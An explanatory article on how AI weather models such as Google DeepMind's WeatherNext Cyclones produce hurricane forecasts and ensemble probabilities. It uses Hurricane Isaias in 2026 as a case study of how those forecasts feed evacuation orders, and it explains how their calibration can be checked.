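# Explaining and calibrating AI weather forecasts used to justify evacuation orders

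## How does a weather forecast become an evacuation order?

An evacuation order is an instruction from a public authority to leave a defined area before a hazard reaches it. Officials usually have to order a hurricane evacuation a day or more ahead, when they have only a forecast to go on. For decades those forecasts came from physics-based models, computer programs that solve the equations of the atmosphere. Since about 2022, weather agencies and technology companies have added AI weather models, which learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes instead of solving the equations. The best AI models now predict a hurricane's path more accurately than physics-based models do. But they are harder to explain, and officials may have to explain why they told thousands of people to leave home.

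Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle on 9 October 2026. It is a useful example of how measurements lead to an evacuation order because the forecasters recorded which models they relied on.

### From measurements to an official forecast

Satellites, balloons, buoys, radar and aircraft supply the measurements. On the night of 7 October an Air Force Reserve aircraft dropped an instrument into the south-west side of Isaias and found winds of 76 knots near the surface. The National Hurricane Center, the federal office in Miami that forecasts hurricanes for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, upgraded the storm to a hurricane based on that reading (*Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7*, 2026).

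Computers then blend the measurements with an earlier short-range forecast to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere, including places with no measurements. Physics-based and AI weather models both start from this estimate, called the initial conditions. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), a physics-based model moves forward from there by solving equations, while an AI model applies relationships among pressure, wind and temperature that it has learned from decades of records.

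AI and physics-based forecasting overlap. The hurricane model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, takes its initial conditions from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs the leading physics-based global model. *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), from the Miami television station Local 10, explains that the DeepMind model learned from a reconstruction of global weather back to 1940 and from an archive of past hurricanes. The DeepMind model is faster, producing a forecast in minutes on a laptop, while a physics-based model takes hours on a supercomputer.

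Because the model is fast, forecasters can run it many times with small differences between runs. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast in it is a member. Google raised the size of its hurricane ensemble from 50 members in 2025 to as many as 1,000 in 2026. Counting the members that predict an event gives a probability forecast, a statement of how likely the event is. If 300 of 1,000 members bring hurricane-force wind to a town, the raw probability is 30 per cent. That probability is calibrated only if events given a 30 per cent chance happen about three times in ten.

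Next, human forecasters compare the models and write the official forecast, which gives the storm's position and strongest wind up to five days ahead. They do this every six hours and have three hours each time. The main American physics-based model finishes about an hour too late, so they use its previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position. They also use consensus aids, which combine several models. One of these, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and corrects its known biases.

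The Center draws a cone around the official track. Forecasters size the cone so that the circle for each forecast hour contains two-thirds of the official track errors from the past five years, according to *Forecast Verification Report*, the Center's yearly audit of its own accuracy (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The two-day circle for the Atlantic in 2026 has a radius of 62 nautical miles (115 km). Because the cone's width is based on past errors, it is the same for storms that are easy or hard to forecast. The cone describes only the path of the storm's centre.

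### Who gives the order

The Center cannot order an evacuation. On 8 October it said residents in the surge warning area should listen to local officials and "evacuate if told to do so."

A county's emergency manager, usually an appointed professional, uses the official forecast to work out which streets will flood, when the wind will close the bridges, and how many people have to leave. The manager then advises an elected official, who usually decides whether to order an evacuation. In the United States, the power to give that order comes from state law, and states divide it differently between governors and local governments. Florida law lets the governor compel an evacuation, but counties usually issue the orders. News reports don't always make clear who issued an order. ABC News' *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (2026) credited the orders in seven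 Florida counties to Governor Ron DeSantis, while the Associated Press' *Hurricane Isaias is expected to get stronger on its way to Florida* (2026) reported that one of the seven, Okaloosa County, announced its own.

In Japan, the mayor of each municipality issues evacuation instructions under the Disaster Countermeasures Basic Act, based on warnings from the national meteorological agency. Residents who stay behind face no penalty. The mayor of a small town can face the same decision as the governor of Florida, with a far smaller staff.

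### Clearance time and the surge zones

A late evacuation order can be worse than none, because it can leave people stuck in their cars on exposed roads during the storm. Emergency managers therefore count back from the hour when tropical-storm-force winds (39 mph or more) are expected to arrive, since high bridges and exposed roads become dangerous then. They subtract the clearance time, which is the number of hours needed to move everyone under the order to safety. This includes the time people need to hear the order, pack, wait in traffic and drive. Clearance time ranges from well under a day in a small county to two days or more around a large coastal city.

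Okaloosa County expected tropical-storm-force winds by midday on Friday 9 October, according to the Crestview News Bulletin's *Okaloosa County declares state of emergency ahead of Isaias* (2026). With a clearance time of 24 hours, the county would have had to issue the evacuation order by noon on Thursday. With a clearance time of 36 hours, the deadline would have been midnight on Wednesday night, less than a day after Isaias became a tropical storm.

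The more clearance time a city needs, the earlier its officials must decide, and earlier forecasts are less accurate. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the Center's mean Atlantic track error in 2025 was 33 nautical miles one day ahead, 53 at two days and 85 at three. The Center issues watches about 48 hours before it expects surge or tropical-storm-force wind to arrive, and warnings about 36 hours before. Officials in a city that needs more than 36 hours to evacuate therefore have to decide before the Center issues a warning.

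Hurricane evacuation zones are based more on storm surge than on wind. Storm surge is seawater that a hurricane's winds push ashore, and it can drown people inside sound houses. A well-built house above the reach of the water will usually protect its occupants from the wind, although a mobile home may not. Wind also reaches far inland, so ordering everyone in its path to leave would fill the roads with people who could have stayed home and lengthen the clearance time for those in the most danger. Planners can also map surge in advance, because it depends heavily on the shape of the seabed and the height of the land. They simulate many possible storms and label the zones by letter, with zone A the first to flood.

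Where storm surge is highest depends heavily on the storm's exact track. Winds circle a hurricane anticlockwise in the northern hemisphere, so on a south-facing coast the highest water comes ashore east of the storm's centre. A 50-mile error in the forecast track can mean that the highest surge hits a neighbouring county instead of the one predicted.

Flash floods and wildfires rarely allow time for this calculation. A flash flood, as usually defined in the United States, begins within six hours of the rain that causes it, and often within three. The Camp Fire of November 2018 started around 6:30 a.m. and was burning in the town of Paradise, California, by about 8 a.m. A weather model can predict dangerous rain or wind a day or more ahead, early enough to station crews and tell people to be ready. But officials usually wait for a river gauge reading or a report of where the fire is before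 ordering an evacuation.

### Isaias, 7 to 9 October 2026

All times are US Central.

- Wednesday 7 October, early morning: Isaias became a tropical storm in the Gulf. Roesler (2026), in *Tropical Storm Isaias forms in Gulf, forecast to rapidly strengthen into hurricane*, reported the forecast of rapid strengthening the same morning.
- Wednesday, 10 a.m.: The Center moved its official track east and issued coastal watches. The new track still lay west of both DeepMind's ensemble mean and HCCA, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026).
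- Wednesday, 5 p.m.: Okaloosa County declared a state of emergency.
- Wednesday, 10:30 p.m.: The Center upgraded Isaias to a hurricane.
- Thursday 8 October, 4 a.m.: The official forecast put a strong hurricane on the northern Gulf coast on Friday. A storm surge warning covered the coast from the mouth of the Mississippi to Steinhatchee, Florida.
- Thursday morning: The Associated Press reported Okaloosa's mandatory order. It covered zones A and B, including coastal parts of Destin and Fort Walton Beach. In Alabama, Gulf Shores and Orange Beach were only encouraging people on low ground to leave.
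- Thursday, later reports: Governor Kay Ivey of Alabama ordered visitors out of Baldwin County, which includes both towns. Orders now applied in seven Florida counties, as Wood (2026), in *Officials have ordered evacuations along the Gulf coast in seven counties*, reported.
- Friday 9 October, late morning: Isaias had reached Category 3, and ABC News reported that surge could reach nine feet in parts of Florida.
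- Friday, 8:30 p.m.: Isaias made landfall near Destin, in Okaloosa County, with winds of 105 mph (Category 2). A gauge at Panama City Beach had recently read 5.6 feet above the normal higher high tide, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update* (2026).

The forecast of 4 a.m. on Thursday was the current one when news of Okaloosa's order spread. A straight line between its positions for Friday afternoon and early Saturday crosses the coast near Gulf Shores, about 65 miles (57 nautical miles) west of Destin. That is an ordinary miss, just inside the radius of the two-day circle, and the timing was right to within about an hour. The county was preparing for a direct hit while the Center's forecasts still allowed landfall anywhere from Mississippi to north-west Florida, so its order did not depend on the line being exact.

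The physics-based models forecast a track further west than the AI models did, and the National Hurricane Center wrote that its track leaned towards DeepMind's ensemble mean and HCCA, its best-performing track guidance of the year. AI guidance therefore helped shape the official forecast that county officials were reading, but that does not mean it caused the orders. The officials quoted by ABC News and the Crestview News Bulletin talked about surge, wind, power cuts and low-lying islands, and none mentioned a model.

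### AI guidance at the National Hurricane Center

Hogsett described 2024 and 2025 as years of learning and building trust in the new tools. The Center worked with Google DeepMind on the hurricane model and also evaluated AI systems from the European Centre and its own parent agency, NOAA. In 2025 its forecasters used AI models in live operations for the first time, alongside their other tools, although output from some of the models sometimes arrived late. The AI models were useful early on for Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica that October. By the autumn of 2026, DeepMind's model was one of the two aids the forecasters trusted most for predicting a storm's track.

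The results for 2025 explain why. Cangialosi and colleagues compared the official forecast with DeepMind's ensemble mean over an identical set of forecasts. These are the mean track errors, in nautical miles:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
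| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Between one and three days ahead, when most evacuation decisions fall, DeepMind's track error in the Atlantic was 15 to 18 per cent smaller than the official forecast's, so the description of its short-range lead as slight seems an understatement. The sample is modest, though. It shrinks from 193 Atlantic forecasts at 12 hours to 59 at five days, many of them successive forecasts of the same storm, and it leaves out the season's first storms, which came before the model was available. On intensity, or wind strength, the two were nearly level in the Atlantic, and the official forecast was better at every range in the eastern Pacific.

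Hogsett nevertheless called the official forecast "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast." For track in 2025, it did not surpass DeepMind's model. The claim holds up better over a longer period. In the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, the official forecast had about 5 per cent more skill than the European physics-based model, the best individual model with a three-year record. DeepMind's model was too new to be included in that comparison. The official forecast also changed less from one cycle to the next than the established models did. For Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track shifted far more than the official one. The official forecast is no longer fully independent of DeepMind's model, because forecasters can see the model's track when they draw their own.

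DeepMind's model kept its lead in track forecasting in 2026. It beat the official track forecast by as much as 30 per cent at five days, according to figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, and reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Those figures combine the Atlantic and the Pacific and stop on 6 September, a month before the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) gives the final count as 10 named storms in the Atlantic and 20 in the eastern Pacific, so the year's evidence comes largely from the Pacific.

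*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that three days before Isaias made landfall, when the storm did not yet have a name, DeepMind's ensembles came closest to the landfall point and predicted the time to within a few hours. The European and American physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day late. The analysis comes from HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded after leading the adoption of AI models at the Center, so he has an interest in the result. But the Center's director, Michael Brennan, also says in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that DeepMind's model beat the others on the path of Isaias, though it did worse than the official forecast on the storm's strength.

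If a resident, an auditor or a court asked an Okaloosa official to defend the order, a good record on track would help but would not be enough. The official would first have to say how likely dangerous water was to reach zones A and B, and why anyone should believe that probability. Second, the official would have to explain the reasoning behind it. The Center's forecasters gave a physical account of why Isaias would turn north, with high pressure building from the east and a trough over the Gulf coast, but the reason they gave for favouring DeepMind's track was its record that year. Finally, the official would have to defend the decision to send people away on Thursday, at that probability and that cost, when a new forecast was never more than six hours away.

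## How do AI weather models produce a range of outcomes?

How much to trust a probability counted from ensemble members depends on why the members differ. AI models do not produce varied forecasts by default, so their developers have had to find ways to make the members differ by about the right amount.

### Why a single AI forecast carries no uncertainty

The first AI models to rival physics-based ones, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, produce a single forecast. Running GraphCast again from the same initial conditions gives the same forecast, with no indication of how far off it could be.

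A single forecast may describe weather that could not happen. GraphCast's developers trained it to minimize the mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome), and the forecast that does this is the average of all the possible outcomes. Suppose a hurricane is equally likely to pass 100 miles east or 100 miles west of a town. The average of the two pressure maps has two shallow dips, each half as deep as the real storm. A forecast of one full-strength storm would score worse on average, because if the storm passed on the other side, the forecast would be wrong on both sides. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) say in *AIFS-CRPS* that this double penalty is why such models produce smoother weather the further ahead they forecast.

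*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) shows this blurring in forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which hit Japan in October 2019. GraphCast's humidity map was blurry a day ahead and blurrier 15 days ahead, much like the average of 50 separate forecasts. Averaging also weakens the wind. If one outcome has a 60-knot east wind and another has a 60-knot west wind, the average wind is zero, although both outcomes are dangerous.

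### Chaotic weather and imperfect models

An ensemble has to cover two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from the weather. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences grow quickly, and measurements of its present state are never exact. Even a perfect model could not predict which of several outcomes will follow. The second is uncertainty about the model. A network learns from a limited number of past hurricanes, and another network trained on the same data from a different random start will learn slightly different rules. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) uses the statistical terms "aleatoric" for the first kind and "epistemic" for the second.

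The traditional way to make an ensemble is to perturb the initial conditions, which means starting each member from a slightly different estimate of the present atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does this in its physics-based ensemble, favouring the disturbances that grow fastest. *Revealing the Potential of Learnable Perturbation Ensemble Forecast Model* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains that ECMWF also makes random changes to the simulated physics. The ensemble therefore covers some of the uncertainty about the model too.

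Perturbed initial conditions work poorly with an AI model that predicts averages. Price and colleagues tried them on GraphCast and needed extra random disturbances to get a reasonable spread. The ensemble was still consistently overconfident, and it beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on only 27 per cent of the quantities compared. Lang and Magnusson point out in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the smoothing that blurs each forecast also removes differences between forecasts. Pooling several networks that all minimise squared error has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues studied another approach, FuXi-ENS, in which the network learns what disturbances to add given the current weather.

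### Diffusion sampling

GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. To forecast the weather 12 hours ahead, it starts with random noise covering the whole globe. A neural network uses the current weather and the weather 12 hours earlier to turn the noise into a rough candidate for how the weather will change, then refines that candidate repeatedly. GenCast adds the final result to the current weather to get the forecast, which becomes the starting point for the next step. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast, with fresh noise at each step.

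GenCast produces a different forecast each time it starts from different noise, and each forecast is as sharp as real weather. The noise therefore represents the chaotic part of the uncertainty. Price and colleagues also perturbed the initial conditions in their tests. But all of GenCast's forecasts come from one trained network, so they share any mistake it has learned about hurricanes.

Refining is slow because the network has to run many times for each step. A 15-day GenCast forecast takes about eight minutes on one of Google's AI chips.

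### Training on the spread itself

More recent models make each step in one pass. They feed random numbers into the network, so that different numbers give different forecasts. With squared error as the training target, this would fail: the average is still the best answer, and the network would learn to ignore the noise. Developers need a score that is best when the spread is right, and most have chosen the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For an ensemble of N members, the "fair" version is

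$$\text{fair CRPS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}|x_n-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2N(N-1)}\sum_{n,m}|x_n-x_m|$$

where each x is one member's forecast and y is what happened. The first term is the members' average miss. The second is half the average gap between two members. Lower scores are better, so the formula adds points for missing and takes points off for disagreement.

If three members forecast winds of 70, 85 and 115 knots and the wind turns out to be 100 knots, they miss by 30, 15 and 15 knots, an average of 20. The gaps between members are 15, 30 and 45 knots, which average 30, and half of that is 15. The score is 20 − 15 = 5 knots. Three members that all forecast 90 knots, the average of the original three, would have scored 10.

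If the wind had turned out to be 90 knots, the unanimous ensemble would have scored a perfect 0 and the varied one about 1.7. So one storm cannot settle whether the spread was right. Over many storms, though, an honest spread gives the best average. Imagine storms that reach either 60 or 100 knots, with equal chances and no way of telling which beforehand. Three models draw their members at random in different ways:

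| Members' forecasts | Average miss | Half the average gap | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80 knots | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 60 or 100, equally often | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 or 120, equally often | 40 | 20 | 20 |

A model scores best when its ensemble members vary as much as the real storms do. It loses 10 points if they vary too little or too much.

This holds for any distribution. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the wind is at most z knots, and G(z) the true probability. A member and the outcome lie on opposite sides of z with probability F(1−G) + G(1−F), and adding this up over every z gives the expected miss. In the same way, half the expected gap between two independent members is the sum of F(1−F) over every z. Subtracting one from the other leaves

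$$\text{expected score} = \int (F-G)^2\,dz + \int G(1-G)\,dz$$

The (F−G)² term is zero only if the forecast distribution matches the true one. The G(1−G) term measures how unpredictable the weather is, and no forecast can reduce it. This term accounts for the 10 knots that even the best model scores in the table.

The ordinary CRPS divides by 2N² instead of 2N(N−1), so it subtracts too little for disagreement between members when the ensemble is small. In the three-member example, it would give 10 knots instead of 5. The difference matters in training because developers use very small ensembles to save computing; Alet and colleagues used two members at a time. But with the fair version, if every member but one matches the outcome exactly, the last member's forecast can take any value without changing the score. Lang and colleagues therefore used an "almost fair" score for ECMWF's AI ensemble,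 weighted 95 per cent fair and 5 per cent ordinary.

### One place at a time

Developers usually calculate the CRPS for each variable at each place separately, then average the results, so the score doesn't show whether an ensemble combines outcomes at different places realistically. Suppose a hurricane will hit exactly one of two counties, with a 50 per cent chance for each. In a good ensemble, the hurricane hits the western county in half the members and the eastern county in the other half. In a bad one, it could hit both counties in half the members and neither in the rest. Both ensembles give each county a 50 per cent chance, so they get the same CRPS, but a governor who relied on the bad one to share out buses and shelters would plan for a hurricane that hits both counties or neither.

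The models that train on CRPS deal with this in different ways:

- **FourCastNet 3**, from the chip company Nvidia, takes in noise patterns that vary over several distances and timescales. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, warn that an unphysical ensemble can achieve a good CRPS point by point. They therefore also apply the score to the forecast's wavelengths, from weather patterns that span the globe down to small ones.
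- **AIFS ENS**, ECMWF's AI ensemble, adds noise at every point of the network's internal grid. Its members also start from the perturbed initial conditions of the physics-based ensemble. Version 2 has run since 12 May 2026 with 51 members, and ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* lists a multi-scale score in place of the almost fair CRPS.
- **FGN** (functional generative network), from Google DeepMind, keeps the score for separate places but uses only 32 random numbers for the entire globe. A change in one of them alters the forecast everywhere at once. Alet and colleagues suspect that the easiest way for the network to get every place right is then to learn how places vary together.

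The explanation for FGN is a conjecture, but the results support it. When Alet and colleagues scored averages and maximums over whole regions, FGN beat GenCast by about 8 per cent, even though GenCast's training covers the whole map together. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that strong winds and low pressure occur together in FGN's storms as they should, once errors in the typical strength of each are accounted for. FGN has visible faults, such as faint honeycomb patterns in some humidity maps.

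### How WeatherNext Cyclones works

WeatherNext Cyclones is the Google DeepMind hurricane model that the National Hurricane Center used for Isaias, and it is a version of FGN. Alet, Andersson and colleagues, in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, set out its design. One member's forecast goes as follows:

1. The network takes in two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, on a grid with points about 28 km apart. They contain temperature, humidity, wind and other variables at 13 levels, plus conditions at the surface. The network also receives a map of land and sea, the time of day and the time of year.
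2. The program draws 32 random numbers. According to the developer kashif, in *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a guide to running the model, these rescale and shift the signals in every normalisation layer, the parts of the network that keep its internal values in a steady range.
3. The network predicts the global weather six hours later. It also predicts the position of any tropical cyclone, its strongest wind, its central pressure and how far its damaging winds extend in each direction.
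4. The newest snapshot replaces the oldest, the program draws 32 new numbers, and the network runs again. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast.
5. A separate tracking program joins the storm's positions into a track.

The storm outputs matter because a 28-km grid is too coarse to show a hurricane's strongest wind. The model learned to produce these outputs from records of nearly 5,000 past storms.

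To cover uncertainty about the model, Google DeepMind trained four networks with the same design from different random starts. Each forecast in the ensemble, called a member, uses one of the four networks from start to finish. For the 50-member ensemble, each network makes 16 forecasts and the program keeps 12 or 13 of them. For the 1,000-member ensemble, each network makes 240 more, and the program again picks evenly from the four.

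Four networks are a small sample, and they share the same design and training data, so they cover only part of the uncertainty about the model. The random start of training can matter a great deal. While developing FGN, Alet and colleagues found that one of their networks produced unstable forecasts and replaced it with one trained from a different random start.

FGN also takes the initial conditions as given, and kashif's example code starts every ensemble member from the same state. The noise can partly compensate for the lack of variation in starting states, because the network trained on imperfect estimates of the atmosphere and learned how far the weather typically differs from them. But none of the inputs indicates when the current estimate is worse than usual, for example because no aircraft has reached the storm yet.

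| Ensemble | What differs between members | Covers chaotic weather? | Covers uncertainty about the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | Initial conditions, random changes to the physics | Yes | Partly |
| GraphCast with perturbations | Initial conditions | Partly, with too little spread | No |
| GenCast | Noise, initial conditions | Yes | No |
| AIFS ENS | Noise, initial conditions | Yes | No |
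| FourCastNet 3 | Noise | Yes | No |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | Noise, choice of four networks | Yes, but from one starting state | Partly |

A "yes" means the method is designed to represent that uncertainty. Testing is needed to determine whether the resulting probabilities match how often events happen.

### From members to a local probability

A raw probability of 12 per cent means that a town gets hurricane-force winds (64 knots or more) in 6 of 50 members, or 120 of 1,000. The probability also depends on the period it covers. The chance of such winds at some point in the next five days is higher than the chance at noon on Friday.

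Because the members are a random sample, another set from the same model would give a slightly different count. For a probability p and N independent members, the typical sampling error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At 12 per cent, the error is about 4.6 percentage points with 50 members and 1 point with 1,000. A second 50-member run from the same starting point could easily give 8 or 16 per cent, and an official might mistake the difference for a change in the weather.

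The larger ensemble helps most with rare events. If the model's true probability for an event is 1 per cent, a 50-member ensemble will miss it about 60 per cent of the time. In a 1,000-member ensemble, about 10 members will show it. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) gives this as the reason for the increase in ensemble size, and cites Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening in 2025 as an example of what a small ensemble could miss.

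Adding members does not remove errors that all the members share. Suppose the members' winds at a town average 52 knots, with a standard deviation of 10 knots in a bell-shaped distribution. About 12 per cent of the members will have winds of at least 64 knots. If every member's wind is 5 knots too weak, the correct figure is about 24 per cent. Going from 50 members to 1,000 would make the 12 per cent estimate more precise but would not correct it.

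AI weather models are known to forecast winds that are too weak in strong storms. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds in 2025's storms at short and medium range, while ECMWF's physics-based ensemble came closer. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe the same persistent tendency in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. WeatherNext Cyclones should have less of this bias because it was trained on wind speeds from storm records as well as gridded data.

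Having only four networks also limits the precision of the estimated probability. Suppose they give the town probabilities of 6, 9, 14 and 19 per cent. The average is 12 per cent, but four other networks could have produced a different average, and the typical error from using only four is nearly 3 percentage points. Drawing more members from the same four networks would not reduce this error.

### From storm tracks to surge

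WeatherNext Cyclones does not predict storm surge, the main hazard behind hurricane evacuation zones. To forecast surge, the National Hurricane Center relies mainly on P-Surge, which starts from the official forecast, not from the AI model's members. According to the National Weather Service, P-Surge combines that forecast with the Center's average errors over five years in storm track, size and strength. NOAA's *P-Surge* describes the result as roughly 500 to 1,000 sets of winds and pressures, each representing a storm that could plausibly occur.

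Each set goes into SLOSH, a physics-based model that calculates how wind and pressure push water over the seabed and onto land. P-Surge then estimates how likely the water is to reach a given height at each place. The AI model affects this probability only through the official forecast. Even if the AI model's 1,000 members agreed unusually closely, or split into two groups heading for different coasts, P-Surge would still spread its storms according to the average errors of past years. The forecast cone has the same limitation. If forecasts have recently become more accurate, a five-year average will tend to spread the storms too widely.

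The surge step also magnifies errors in the storm forecast other than track errors. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Sea, Lake, and Overland Surges from Hurricanes (SLOSH)*, small changes in a storm's strength, size or forward speed can change the surge enormously. The SLOSH model adds its own errors, such as those from an inaccurate map of the seabed. These are usually much smaller than the errors from the storm forecast, but they affect every run, so simulating more storms does not average them out.

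In principle, each AI ensemble member could supply the input for its own surge model run, which would keep the range of surge forecasts specific to the storm. WeatherNext Cyclones already predicts a storm's position, central pressure and the distance from its centre to its strongest winds. That distance has a large effect on surge, but it is the output with the least published evidence behind it. Alet and colleagues report improvements in internal tests but left it out of their published evaluation because the storm records contain too few measurements of it.

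## Does a 30 per cent chance from an AI model mean 30 per cent?

Events that WeatherNext Cyclones gives a 30 per cent chance happen closer to 30 per cent of the time, across storms worldwide, than events given the same chance by the leading physics-based ensemble. Nobody knows how reliable the figure is for a single county, because no county has had enough storms to check.

One storm is not enough to check a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of hurricane-force wind, because the same forecast gives a 70 per cent chance that the wind will not arrive. An auditor has to collect many forecasts of about 30 per cent and count how often the wind arrived.

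That count is still needed after training on CRPS, because a trained network can fall short of the best score. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports that weather forecasts from an AI climate model had a spread within 4 per cent of the right size from the third day onward. It still warns that calibration is "not automatic" for a model trained on an ensemble score.

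### Four checks and what they miss

A reliability diagram groups past forecasts by probability and compares each group with what happened. Alet and colleagues, whose paper on WeatherNext Cyclones appeared in *Nature* in August 2026, use groups 10 percentage points wide. For each group, they plot the average forecast probability against the share of cases in which the event occurred, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. They use the average rather than the group's midpoint because forecasts of rare events bunch at the low end. For rapid intensification (a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's strongest wind within 24 hours), forecasts of 24 per cent are more common than forecasts of 28 per cent, so the 20-to-30 group averages less than 25 per cent.

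A forecast can pass this check without helping anyone decide when to leave. If hurricane-force wind reaches a town in 30 per cent of cases, a forecaster who gives 30 per cent every time will produce a point exactly on the diagonal.

The Brier score shows the difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with an event counting as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower is better. If all the forecasts in a group k have the same probability, the score splits into three parts:

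$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here N is the number of forecasts, n_k is the number in group k, p_k is their probability, ō_k is the share of them for which the event happened, and ō is that share across all forecasts. Reliability measures the distance from the diagonal. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate dangerous cases from safe ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is.

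Suppose a town has 200 cases. In 100 of them the weather looks fairly safe, and hurricane-force wind arrives in 10. In the other 100 the weather looks threatening, and the wind arrives in 50.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 10% or 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
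| C | 0% or 60% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Forecaster C is overconfident but still has a better Brier score than A, whose calibration is perfect. A better Brier score therefore does not prove better calibration, and an auditor needs to see the reliability part separately. Small samples also inflate that part. In a group of 20 forecasts of 30 per cent, chance alone adds about 0.01 to it, as much as C's overconfidence does.

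For quantities such as a storm's position or wind speed, auditors can use the spread-skill ratio. The spread is the square root of the members' average variance around their mean, and the "skill" is the root mean square error of that mean. A ratio of 1 means the spread is about as large as the typical error, and a ratio below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident. Small ensembles need a correction because averaging only a few members adds some error to the mean. *RainAtlas* (2026), a rainfall dataset with its own tests, multiplies the ratio by √((M+1)/M) for M members, which raises it by 1 per cent for 50 members and 5 per cent for nine.

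The ratio cannot distinguish between two faults with very different consequences. Suppose a model's forecast winds for a town follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 knots, and 30 per cent of the ensemble members reach hurricane force.

- If the real uncertainty is 11.2 knots, the ratio is 0.89 and the true chance is 32 per cent.
- If the spread is right but every member is 5 knots too weak, the error is √(10² + 5²), again 11.2 knots, and the ratio is again 0.89. The true chance is now 49 per cent.

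The auditor can tell these apart with a rank histogram. For each case, the auditor sorts the members from weakest to strongest wind and notes where the real wind falls among them. With 49 members there are 50 possible places, including below all of them and above all of them, and over many cases each place should get 2 per cent of the outcomes. If the spread is too narrow, the histogram is U-shaped because the real wind falls outside the ensemble too often. The histogram is dome-shaped if the spread is too wide, and slopes up towards the high end if the members are too weak.

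But opposite errors can cancel. If the forecast winds are slightly too weak on one coast and slightly too strong on another, the two coasts' histograms slope in opposite directions, and combining them gives a nearly flat histogram.

### Right on average, wrong for one coast

These checks are all averages, so each can hide local errors that matter. For example, a model might issue 100 forecasts of 30 per cent for the Gulf coast and 100 for the Atlantic coast. If the event follows 45 times on the Gulf and 15 times on the Atlantic, the total is 60 out of 200, or 30 per cent, and the point sits exactly on the diagonal. But a Gulf official who trusts the 30 per cent forecast faces a 45 per cent risk.

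Calibration errors for different storm types can cancel out in the same way. For example, a model's members might always spread over 100 km, while the ensemble mean misses storms on a steady course by 60 km and storms that turn sharply by 128 km. If the two types are equally common, the root mean square error is 100 km, so the overall ratio of spread to error is 1, even though the ensemble is badly overconfident about the storms that turn.

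In real models, this kind of cancelling happens across lead times. Bonev and colleagues report that FourCastNet 3 has ratios near 1. But its members spread too widely at the start of a forecast and too narrowly between about one and eight days ahead, the range in which officials make most evacuation decisions.

*Xaurora* (2026), a paper on another AI weather model, uses a stricter version of the check. It groups places by how much the ensemble members disagree, then compares spread with error within each group. Errors should be larger where the members disagree more. A developer cannot pass by stretching every ensemble by the same factor, because that leaves the slope of the relationship unchanged.

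An auditor can split any of the four checks by coast, season or storm type. Each split leaves fewer cases in every group.

### How many storms would a county need?

Suppose an auditor has n independent cases in which a model gave a 30 per cent chance. The share of hits has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / n), and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. To pin the true rate down to within 10 percentage points, the auditor needs

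$$n = 0.3 \times 0.7 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 81$$

Checking a 30 per cent forecast to within 5 percentage points takes 323 cases. With only 20 cases, the margin is about 20 points, so six hits would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 10 to 50 per cent.

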